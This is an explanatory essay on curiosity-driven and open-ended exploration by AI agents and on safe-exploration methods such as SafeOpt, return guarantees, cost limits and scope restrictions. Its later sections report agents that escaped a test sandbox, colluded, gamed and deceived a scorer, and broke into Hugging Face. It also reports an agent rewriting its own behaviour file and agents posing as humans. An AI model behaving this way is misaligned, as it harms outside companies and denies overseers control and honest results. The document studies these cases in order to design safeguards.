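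*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), by Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, addresses how an agent chooses actions. Amayuelas and colleagues report that the researchers trained a policy to choose actions that would most improve the predictions of a fixed model learning in context, and that the method worked only when the actions did not change the environment. It might therefore help an agent decide which files of a billing program to read, since reading does not change the program, but it would be less suitable for deciding which settings to change. The study also leaves open how to keep what the model has learned.

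Another objection is that agents with tools already run commands and observe the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, and cite the agents that saw planted solutions and ignored them. This is weak evidence, because the agents' predictions could have improved even though they ignored the solutions.

The third objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that this usually happens before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot use it to revise a prediction about something it has just seen. They regard meta-reinforcement learning as a step closer, because the agent adapts between attempts. But the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained gathered information to earn a later task reward, not to improve their predictions, so these agents do not clearly meet the third requirement.

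### Were the island agents curious?

Cloos and colleagues did not design their experiment around these requirements, but it provides evidence on most of them.

| Requirement | Evidence from the island | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict | Agent 9 correctly predicted the result of a throw while falling. | Shown in single cases |
| 2. Improve | Experienced agents beat newcomers on three of four goals. | Not shown directly |
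| 3. Act to learn | Some agents ran experiments that nobody had asked for. | Untested |
| 4. Retain | Skills survived the hourly resets and disappeared when the researchers deleted the notes. | Shown for skills |
| 5. Choose | Agents decided for themselves what to try and what to investigate. | Shown within the island, though no agreed test exists |

The evidence is strongest for the fourth requirement, because the deletions come close to the proposed test. The main difference is that the researchers measured success at a goal instead of prediction accuracy. This also makes it unclear whether the second requirement is met, because an agent could build more towers by following a recipe in its notes without predicting anything better.

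The third requirement is the hardest to judge. Agent 9's experiments look like attempts to learn, but a language model may write "let me test this" just because people often do. Agent 12 learned little about the island from its drawings after the first few. Removing the file that called the agents curious does not count as removing a learning signal, since nobody knows whether the agents have one.

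Researchers could answer much of this with two further experiments. First, they could ask experienced agents and newcomers to predict where 50 different throws will land, then repeat the questions after deleting the relevant notes. Second, they could offer an agent two routes to the same goal, one past familiar blocks and one past an object whose behaviour it does not yet know, and record which it takes. Some of the unfamiliar objects should behave at random to help separate curiosity from a preference for novelty, since an agent that wants to learn should lose interest in those after a while.

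## What can go wrong when exploration has no fixed end?

A robot that maps a building can stop when it runs out of frontiers. In open-ended exploration, the agent keeps choosing new objectives and no final goal ends the search. Suppose the agent with the billing program keeps exploring after it has repaired the fault. It could run an unfamiliar command to see what happens and erase the customer records. It could spend its whole budget investigating oddities and leave new faults unrepaired. It could decide to make the program as simple as possible and remove features that customers need. Or it could try to answer a question by entering the bank's computers without permission.

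Exploration with no fixed end carries four separate risks: irreversible harm, lost effort, objectives that depart from the designer's purpose, and action outside the permitted scope. A mathematical proof is relevant to irreversible harm, and the best evidence about acting outside the permitted scope comes from a break-in at a real company in July 2026.

### Harm from a single try

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Researchers call such environments *ergodic*. The island in the experiment by Cloos and colleagues was close to ergodic. When Agent 9 threw the ring to see how far it would go, the ring disappeared into the sea. The program put it back at the next hourly reset, but a real company has no such reset.

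Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that have to learn without this assumption. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, as time passes,

best possible value − value of the agent's policy → 0

with probability 1 in every computable environment, which means every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate as accurately as anyone likes. Value is the expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both values start from wherever the agent is now, so an agent stuck in a pit with no exit counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there.

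The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or an asymptotically optimal agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

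The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it presses a red button five times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum.
2. The agent never makes the sixth press, so its experience is the same in both environments and it acts the same way in both.
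3. In the imagined environment, pressing the button has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption, so the gap never closes.
4. The agent is therefore not optimal in the imagined environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must keep pressing the button forever, and the same argument applies to any course of action a program could carry out. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent, that limit is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

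### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. An agent with this guarantee would also eventually erase the customer records if it kept having a real chance to.

The No Heaven assumption is mild because it allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as the reward is not close to the maximum nearly all the time. Cohen and colleagues add that the same result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known so far.

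The guarantee is much more demanding, because the agent must allow for the possibility that the sixth press leads to paradise when the first five did nothing. An agent that weighs probabilities can give up instead. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay is only 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops. It is not asymptotically optimal, because it may miss a permanent reward of 1, but Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable.

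Simple methods such as ε-greedy have this kind of guarantee only in a much narrower set of environments. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a curious Atari agent will meet with disaster, and because it doesn't specify when a disaster would happen, it is of little use in judging an agent that runs for a week. It does rule out building an agent that is certain to find the best behaviour in any environment without ever causing a disaster that it remains able to cause.

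"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. An agent working in a sealed copy of the billing program can't reach the real records, so it satisfies the theorem for that event without losing anything it needs. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself.

### Exploring under a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an older program. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor act. The more information it expects to gain from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control.

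The probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor provably falls to zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite and it can only learn a finite amount. In the long run, Mentee also provably earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where some squares gave a reward and others contained traps that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison favoured Mentee, the only agent guided by a mentor that knew where the traps were, so it mainly shows how valuable safe guidance is.

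A mentor can protect the agent even from dangers the mentor wouldn't recognise, because some disastrous sequences of actions are too complicated for a person ever to try. But Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour, and its designer has to find a mentor who is safe to follow. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. It can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own judgement, if it wrongly assumes that an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one.

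### Effort that never returns to the task

An exploring agent can fail to do what its designer wanted without damaging anything. If it has no final goal, nothing requires it to return to its task, and there is always something else to try. The clearest evidence comes from games, where some agents stayed near a noisy television and others could get more reward by wandering around a room than by picking up a coin.

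Outside games, wasted effort is harder to recognise because a search can look useless until it succeeds. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, a system that improves programs with a language model, in *Position* (2025). FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins, so someone who checked after 900,000 could reasonably have called the search a waste.

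If the agent produces new results faster than people can check them, people may also waste time on findings that are novel but worthless. This is a realistic concern, because people found AutoDiscovery's surprising hypotheses no more useful than the others.

### Objectives that depart from the purpose

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which an open-ended system can depart from what its designer wants:

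| Level | Meaning | Example: billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including safety | Customers receive correct bills |
| Explicit incentives | What the system rewards | Finding behaviour that the agent did not predict |
| Agent incentives | What the agent comes to pursue | Feeding the program damaged invoices, which often produce surprises |

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants accurate classification rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good, so the gap between the incentive and the ideal objective is wide from the start.

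Biological evolution shows how the bottom two rows can differ. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and people feel hungry because hunger kept their ancestors alive. Where food is plentiful, the same hunger contributes to obesity. People also use birth control, which prevents the reproduction that evolution favoured.

The evidence from language-model agents is more anecdotal. Sheth and colleagues relay a report about OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that runs on a language model. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. An agent can drift this way without any change to its weights because its own notes steer its later choices. Those notes can include false beliefs, such as the ones some island agents recorded as verified.

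In another reported case, a user told an OpenClaw agent to ask before acting on her emails. When the agent's working memory filled up, its program shortened the memory and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent was doing a task rather than exploring, so the case is not direct evidence about curiosity. But the longer any agent runs, the more times its program has to shorten its memory, and an open-ended agent may run for months.

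### Does the value of open-ended search make it unsafe?

People use open-ended search to look for results that nobody foresaw, so it is hard to know beforehand whether those results will be safe. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a tension between creativity and control.

Sheth and colleagues make the argument more precise by adopting a definition of open-ended systems that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024. The system's outputs must stay novel, meaning that an observer who stops learning about the system will eventually find later outputs harder to predict. They must also be learnable, meaning that an observer who has watched for longer predicts them better. For example, someone who stopped watching in January might predict June's outputs less well than February's, and less well than a colleague who kept watching until May.

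A safety check in January has the same limitation. It estimates

risk = expected harm of an output, given what the observer knows now

and passes the system if the risk is below a threshold. Later outputs may be of a kind the observer did not foresee, so Sheth and colleagues conclude that one test before release is not enough and that checks must continue for as long as the system runs.

This conclusion is sound, but the definition only guarantees that outputs will be surprising, and surprising outputs can be harmless. A program that kept inventing chess openings could meet both conditions, and the worst it could produce is a bad opening. The argument is strongest where outputs can cause damage, such as commands on a company's servers or designs for dangerous biological agents. Sheth and colleagues accept this distinction and would allow much freer exploration in art and games than in science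 or robotics.

They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows growth without enough security, but ordinary software that grows quickly often has the same problem, so it doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

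The case for open-ended search is that directed search can miss the most important ideas. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that researchers could not tell for many years how useful deep neural networks would be, so a field that funded only the methods that looked most promising might have dropped them. They compare two societies that want to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, and the other has a central agency that assigns their work and restricts what they can share. The controlled society would probably make little progress, but the free one might also publish better ways to make weapons.

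They also argue that departing from the original incentive can be good. Evolution never rewarded justice or art for their own sake, and people value both because they are not bound to maximise reproduction. But if evolution had been a designer that wanted as many descendants as possible, people who use birth control would be its failure. Whoever builds an open-ended system is in that designer's position, and would have to hope that people can accept the system's new purposes.

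Supporters also point out that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating unusual situations for testing other AI systems. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say the methods still need safety checks of their own. Another argument for open-ended systems is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without anyone controlling them, but events in July 2026 showed that such cooperation can be dangerous.

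### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and use weaknesses in software. The agents ran in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents got out of the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

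Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They therefore got past the barriers separating them from one another, from the internet and from another company's systems. An internal research model drove most of the activity.

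Many of the agents had by mistake been given impossible tasks. They soon found ways to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer if it could see how they got it. They were wrong, but because of this belief they studied the scorer and looked for ways to deceive it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records showing how scoring worked.

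The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their permitted scope. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they were inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group cooperated well, but towards a goal that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted.

Hugging Face's investigators instead believe the agents were looking for benchmark materials such as reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators worked from about 17,600 recorded actions, while Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote before acting, which is more direct evidence of motive. The two accounts overlap. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), which has the same title as the full report, lists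 learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason for joining, but it also lists finding solutions to particular tasks.

The motive is still uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and focused on events between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), the records were also incomplete and the investigators used AI agents to help analyse them.

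### Exploration, pursuit of a score, or both?

The agents explored in the sense used since the first section. They identified that they did not know how the scorer worked and set objectives for finding out. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others and complained about duplication. An agent acted as a scout when it gave up its own chances so that the others could see how the scorer reacted.

But the reports give no sign that the agents wanted this knowledge for its own sake. Almost everything they investigated was connected with passing the test, so they were exploring to get extrinsic reward, or at least a high score, which such rewards train agents to seek. The breach therefore does little to show that intrinsic rewards for novelty or learning are dangerous, but it is good evidence that agents pursuing a badly designed score are more dangerous when they are skilled at exploring.

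It also shows that exploration can become, in effect, open-ended even when the task has a defined end. An agent with a solvable task can stop once it has the answer, but the agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to finish.

The scoring rule gave them no reason to give up. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent received the same failing result whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a cheat escapes notice with probability p. The expected scores are

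admitting failure: 0

cheating: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If an agent gains 1 point by cheating unnoticed and loses nothing when caught, any chance of escaping notice makes cheating the better choice. If it lost 1 point when caught, cheating would be worth 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the chance of going unnoticed, so cheating would be the better choice only if p were above one half.

Knox thinks this was probably one cause among several. The agents were taking a test, so their behaviour must also reflect what they had learned in earlier training. An Anthropic experiment, which Financiarul also describes, supports this explanation. A model repeatedly rewarded for shortcuts became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. It is still unclear whether particular training runs produced the July behaviour,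 and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine this.

### Other incidents and later findings

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two major incidents besides the breach. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to work together on their tasks, and agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to deceive people. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because doing so treats them as people and obscures the real issues. In July, those issues included impossible tasks, a scoring rule that did not penalize cheating and an environment that failed to contain the agents.

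On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the breach. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. The complaint also describes an agent that got out of a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

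Newer models may cheat less often. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for risks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But the July test started tens of thousands of agents, and a rate of 0.8 per cent would still mean about 80 cheating agents in a group of 10,000. If the agents could communicate, as those in July did, they might all be able to use a method that one of them found.

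## How can exploration be kept within safe limits?

A mentor who knows the dangers can keep an agent away from them, but many agents have to explore without one. Designers can instead restrict which settings an agent tests, require that it be able to return, cap the average harm it may cause, or limit what its commands can reach. Each limit rules out some discoveries, and none protects against all four risks of open-ended exploration.

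### Expanding a region known to be safe

A doctor who treats a spinal injury with electrical stimulation wants to find the best setting without ever trying a painful one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems like this. The agent has a list of settings with unknown scores and must find the best one without testing any that scores below a threshold h.

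The agent starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a number L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores, gives each setting a confidence interval:

mean ± √β × standard deviation

A larger β makes the interval wider and the agent more cautious. In each round, the agent takes four steps:

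1. It updates the *safe set*. A setting belongs to the set if, for some setting already in it, lower bound − L × distance ≥ h.
2. It finds the *expanders*, the safe settings whose testing could enlarge the set. For these, upper bound − L × distance ≥ h for at least one setting outside the set.
3. It finds the safe settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set.
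4. From the settings found in steps 2 and 3, it tests the one with the widest interval.

Suppose a robot's gripper has five speeds, each with a score, and it breaks the glass it is holding at any speed that scores below 50. The scores of neighboring speeds differ by at most 15 points. The agent started with speed 2 and has tested it several times.

| Speed | Confidence interval | In the safe set? | Could testing it enlarge the set? | Could it be the best? |
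|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 to 68 | Yes: 70 − 15 = 55 | No: 68 − 45 = 23 | No: 68 is below 70 |
| 2 | 70 to 78 | Yes: known from the start | No: 78 − 30 = 48 | Yes |
| 3 | 58 to 92 | Yes: 70 − 15 = 55 | Yes: 92 − 15 = 77 | Yes |
| 4 | 42 to 100 | No: 70 − 30 = 40 | | |
| 5 | 30 to 100 | No: 70 − 45 = 25 | | |

The agent tests speed 3, which has a wider interval than speed 2. If the result narrows that speed's interval to between 68 and 76, the agent can add speed 4 to the safe set, because 68 − 15 is 53. It can't add speed 5 yet, because 68 − 30 is only 38.

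### Safe settings that the agent never finds

Suppose speed 3 scores only 60. Even if the agent knew this score exactly, its worst-case estimate for speed 4 would be 60 − 15 = 45, so it would never try speed 4. That is the right decision if speed 4 scores 48 and breaks the glass. But speed 5 might score 62, and on a gripper with more speeds, speeds 6 and 7 might score 77 and 92. All three would be safe, and the last two would beat everything in the starting region, but the agent would never find them.

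SafeOpt guarantees, with a high probability that the designer chooses, that every test is safe and that the agent eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach through safe steps. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that an agent with a poor set of safe starting points and cautious parameters may never get beyond the region where it began. Adding a safe starting point in each region would solve the problem, but someone would already have to know those points.

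*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses an optimistic bound to decide what is safe, which lets the agent search separate regions but weakens the safety guarantee. According to the paper's formula, if the bound is above the model's average estimate, the guaranteed probability that a test is safe is less than one half. The method therefore suits problems where an occasional failure is tolerable, such as training a gripper with plastic cups.

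### How safe is SafeOpt in practice?

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a similar algorithm without a safety limit. In one test, which used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, the agent had to keep muscle activity above a threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, while the unrestricted algorithm soon chose an unsafe one.

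In another test, the algorithms recommended films from a set of real ratings and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the unrestricted algorithm's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below that threshold, while SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all acceptable. Sui and colleagues report that, across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

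Testing expanders also helped. In simulations, a simpler algorithm that always tested the safe setting with the highest upper bound did worse than SafeOpt on average, because it sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

The guarantee depends on a correct L and accurate confidence intervals. If the gripper's score can actually change by 25 points per step, speed 4 could score as low as 43 when the agent adds it to the safe set. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular versions of SafeOpt omit L and rely on the intervals alone. If the intervals are wrong, the supposedly safe set can contain unsafe settings, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) illustrates.

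Of the four risks, SafeOpt mainly addresses irreversible harm. It can also limit lost effort, because the agent can stop once the intervals are narrow enough for every setting it would still test. But it cannot correct a score that differs from what the designer wants, or contain an agent that can do more than choose from the list.

### Keeping a way back

A SafeOpt agent can pick any safe setting at any time, but a robot has to travel between places, and a safe place can be a trap. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift back up. They require that if someone recalls the agent at an unpredictable time,

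chance of getting home ≥ safety level

The designer sets the safety level, such as 0.98. The agent can then use any ordinary exploration bonus, as long as its plan meets that level.

The agent needs one way back that is likely to work given what it knows now. Suppose only one of two paths leads home, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a wrong choice is fatal. A way home exists, but the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it.

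Planning with averages is also not enough, because it can overstate a robot's chance of getting back. Suppose a door is equally likely to always open from the far side or never open from that side. In an averaged model, each try has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the robot has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting back within ten tries. Its real chance is 50 per cent, however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a plan of this kind exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Their agent therefore calculates a lower limit on its chance of getting home, which is quicker but makes it reject some safe plans.

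The method was tested with a simulated rover on a real map of Mars covering two square kilometres. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the map's entropy.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
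| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover learned least without a safety requirement because it soon got stuck in a crater. With a requirement, it learned more when it could take more risk. However, a safety level of 0.70 allows a 30 per cent chance that the rover cannot return, which would be hard to accept for a real mission. At a level of 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

A rover that planned with the averaged model did as badly as the one without a safety requirement, even with the level set at 0.98. Calculating safety properly took 5.9 seconds per step at a level of 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration.

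*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an agent that gradually expands the set of places it treats as safe. The agent adds a place only if it expects the place to be safe, can reach it, and can return from it to a place already in the set.

To use the method, the designer must give the agent realistic probabilities for the different ways its environment might work. The agent also has to learn something about a place before entering it, as the rover does with its cameras. The agent never explores anything beyond a step it can't reverse, even if the discovery would be worth losing the robot.

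Ensuring that an agent can always return prevents only one kind of irreversible harm. A robot can break a vase and still drive home. Such an agent could also explore forever, pursue the wrong objective, or enter another company's computers and leave.

### Capping the average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* covers other kinds of harm by giving the agent a second signal. As well as reward, it receives a cost whenever something bad happens, such as a collision. The agent must then find the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

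expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Keeping cost separate from reward prevents the agent from making up for extra collisions with a higher score.

This limit applies to an average. Suppose d is one collision per run, and two robots each complete 100 runs. One collides once in every run, while the other completes 99 runs without a collision and then collides 100 times in the last. Both average one collision per run and so meet the limit, but neither is acceptable if a single collision could kill someone.

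A guarantee at every step is much stricter, but its strength depends on whether the probability applies to each step separately or to the whole run. If each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of being safe throughout. SafeOpt's guarantee is stronger because its probability covers all the tests together.

Many published results concern average total cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, is designed around limits on expected total cost. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the limit is 25 for a run of 1,000 steps.

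A proof of zero safety violations may apply only to an agent's average behavior. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent exceeds its limit only during an initial estimation phase, and by a bounded amount. But the proof measures violations for whole policies, so it does not rule out individual harmful actions.

### What happens when the limit is zero?

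Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained simulated robots with a cost limit of zero and recorded how often a run contained any violation. They compared several methods:

- CPO ignores reward while the policy is over the limit and only reduces cost.
- PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and raise the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit.
- CUP improves the policy and then moves it back towards the limit.
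- SB-TRPO, their own method, requires each update to achieve about 75 per cent of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

The table gives averages over five training runs for two tasks with a simulated car.

| Method | Circle: runs with a violation | Circle: reward | Goal: runs with a violation | Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1% | 7.5 | 34% | 2.1 |
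| CPO | 1% | 1.0 | 18% | −0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 19% | 13 | 25% | 0.3 |
| PPO-Lag | 14% | 8.7 | 55% | 2.6 |
| CUP | 25% | 9.6 | 85% | 6.1 |

On the circle task, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned far more reward. On the harder goal task, CPO had the fewest violations of these five methods, but its negative reward suggests it hardly did the task. CUP earned the most reward but broke the limit in 85 per cent of runs. Setting the limit to zero therefore did not eliminate violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards when the robot is in use.

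Allowing some cost did not reliably improve performance. Raising the cost limit to 15 for the competing methods made them less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward.

These figures are for trained policies. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no damage. An agent that learns in the real world needs a limit that holds from its first attempt.

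### Staying under the cap while learning

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, which the designer can train in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the method, SOOPER, adds the safety penalties so far to a pessimistic forecast of those that will follow if the agent takes the action and then uses the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

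Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the forecast is 3 plus a penalty of 2 for uncertainty. Without discounting, the total is 9, so the agent acts. On a less familiar route, the penalty might be 4, which would raise the total to 11, and the agent would fall back.

The penalty comes from disagreement among several learned models, which some curious agents use as a reward. SOOPER rewards disagreement inside a simulation built from the learned models, where the agent can explore freely, and penalizes it in the real environment.

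The method kept average cost within the limit on all five simulated tasks where conditions differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

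These results are for average cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the models' uncertainty is realistic. The agent may miss a better route if it can't show that the first steps are safe enough. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for later work: guarantees for particular states and learning without resets.

A cost limit can cover any harm that the designer can describe and measure, including some actions outside the permitted scope, but it does not cover harms missing from the cost signal. It also does not stop an agent from wasting effort or pursuing a reward that differs from the designer's purpose.

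### Limits for language-model agents

SafeOpt's distance measure does not work well for an agent that types commands. Two neighbouring gripper speeds have similar effects, but "delete the test records" and "delete the records" differ by one word and could have very different results. No designer can give a useful value of L for commands, so limiting what the commands can reach is more practical.

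The table shows how five such limits would apply to the agent with the billing program. These limits are recommendations, because incidents show how a limit can fail but not how much harm it usually prevents.

| Limit | What the designer must know | What the agent may fail to discover | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: it can reach only listed files and servers | What the task requires | A cause outside the list, such as a fault at the bank | Harm within the list, lost effort, wrong objectives |
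| Permissions: some commands need a person's approval | Which commands are dangerous | Anything the person refuses or has no time to check | Harm from approved commands, lost effort, wrong objectives |
| Budget: it has a fixed number of commands | Roughly how much work the task needs | Anything that takes longer to find | A single harmful command, wrong objectives, action outside the scope |
| Reversible actions: it can make only changes that someone can undo | Which effects are permanent | How real customers and banks respond | Lost effort, wrong objectives, reading private data |
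| Simulated world: it explores a copy first | How the real system behaves | Anything the copy leaves out | Lost effort, wrong objectives, escape from the copy |

**Scope and permissions** work best if software enforces them. An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is only text in the agent's memory, and one assistant lost such an instruction when its program shortened that memory. If the agent's account has no right to delete customer records, the agent can't delete them even if it forgets the instruction. The billing agent could be allowed to read all the code and edit a copy freely, but be required to get approval before changing the live program.

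If the agent asks a person to approve every command, the person may soon approve requests without reading them. Asking only about permanent or far-reaching actions leaves more time for each decision, but someone has to classify the commands correctly first.

A **budget** limits wasted effort and the number of chances for something to go wrong. It should cover the whole team, because 50 sub-agents with 200 commands each could run 10,000 commands between them. It should also stop the agents automatically, because people may react too slowly, as OpenAI allegedly did in September.

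**Reversible actions** let a software agent undo changes it makes while exploring. The agent can save a copy of the database before each experiment and restore it afterwards. Someone should test the restoration first, in case the backup doesn't work. Emails and payments can wait in a queue until a person has checked them.

### Exploring a simulated world first

In the island experiment, agents explored a **simulated world**. Cloos and colleagues cut each agent off from the internet, the other agents and the simulator's code. The agents could act on the island only through six commands, and the software can save a world and resume it later. An agent could therefore throw objects into the sea without harming anything real.

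The agents' discoveries made them better at several goals on the same island, so isolating agents in a sandbox does not prevent useful learning. But Cloos and colleagues did not compare them with agents outside the sandbox, so they did not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. They also did not test whether what the agents learned would work in another world.

A copy of the billing program could contain invented customers and an imitation of the bank's payment service. But if the imitation accepts every payment, the agent won't learn what happens when a real bank rejects one. It could also learn a dangerous habit, such as sending the same payment several times because the copy ignores duplicates.

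The copy may also have properties that its designers don't know about, like the jumping throw on the island. That throw was harmless, but an agent that explores a test environment thoroughly could similarly find an unknown way out. The July breach began in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The copy is therefore safer if it contains no real passwords or customer data that an escaped agent could use.

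Designers could measure the value of these limits by giving the same agent copies of the billing program with hidden faults and adding one limit at a time. They would count permanent changes, attempts to leave the permitted scope, and faults repaired. The first two counts would show what each limit prevents, and the third would show how much it reduces useful work.
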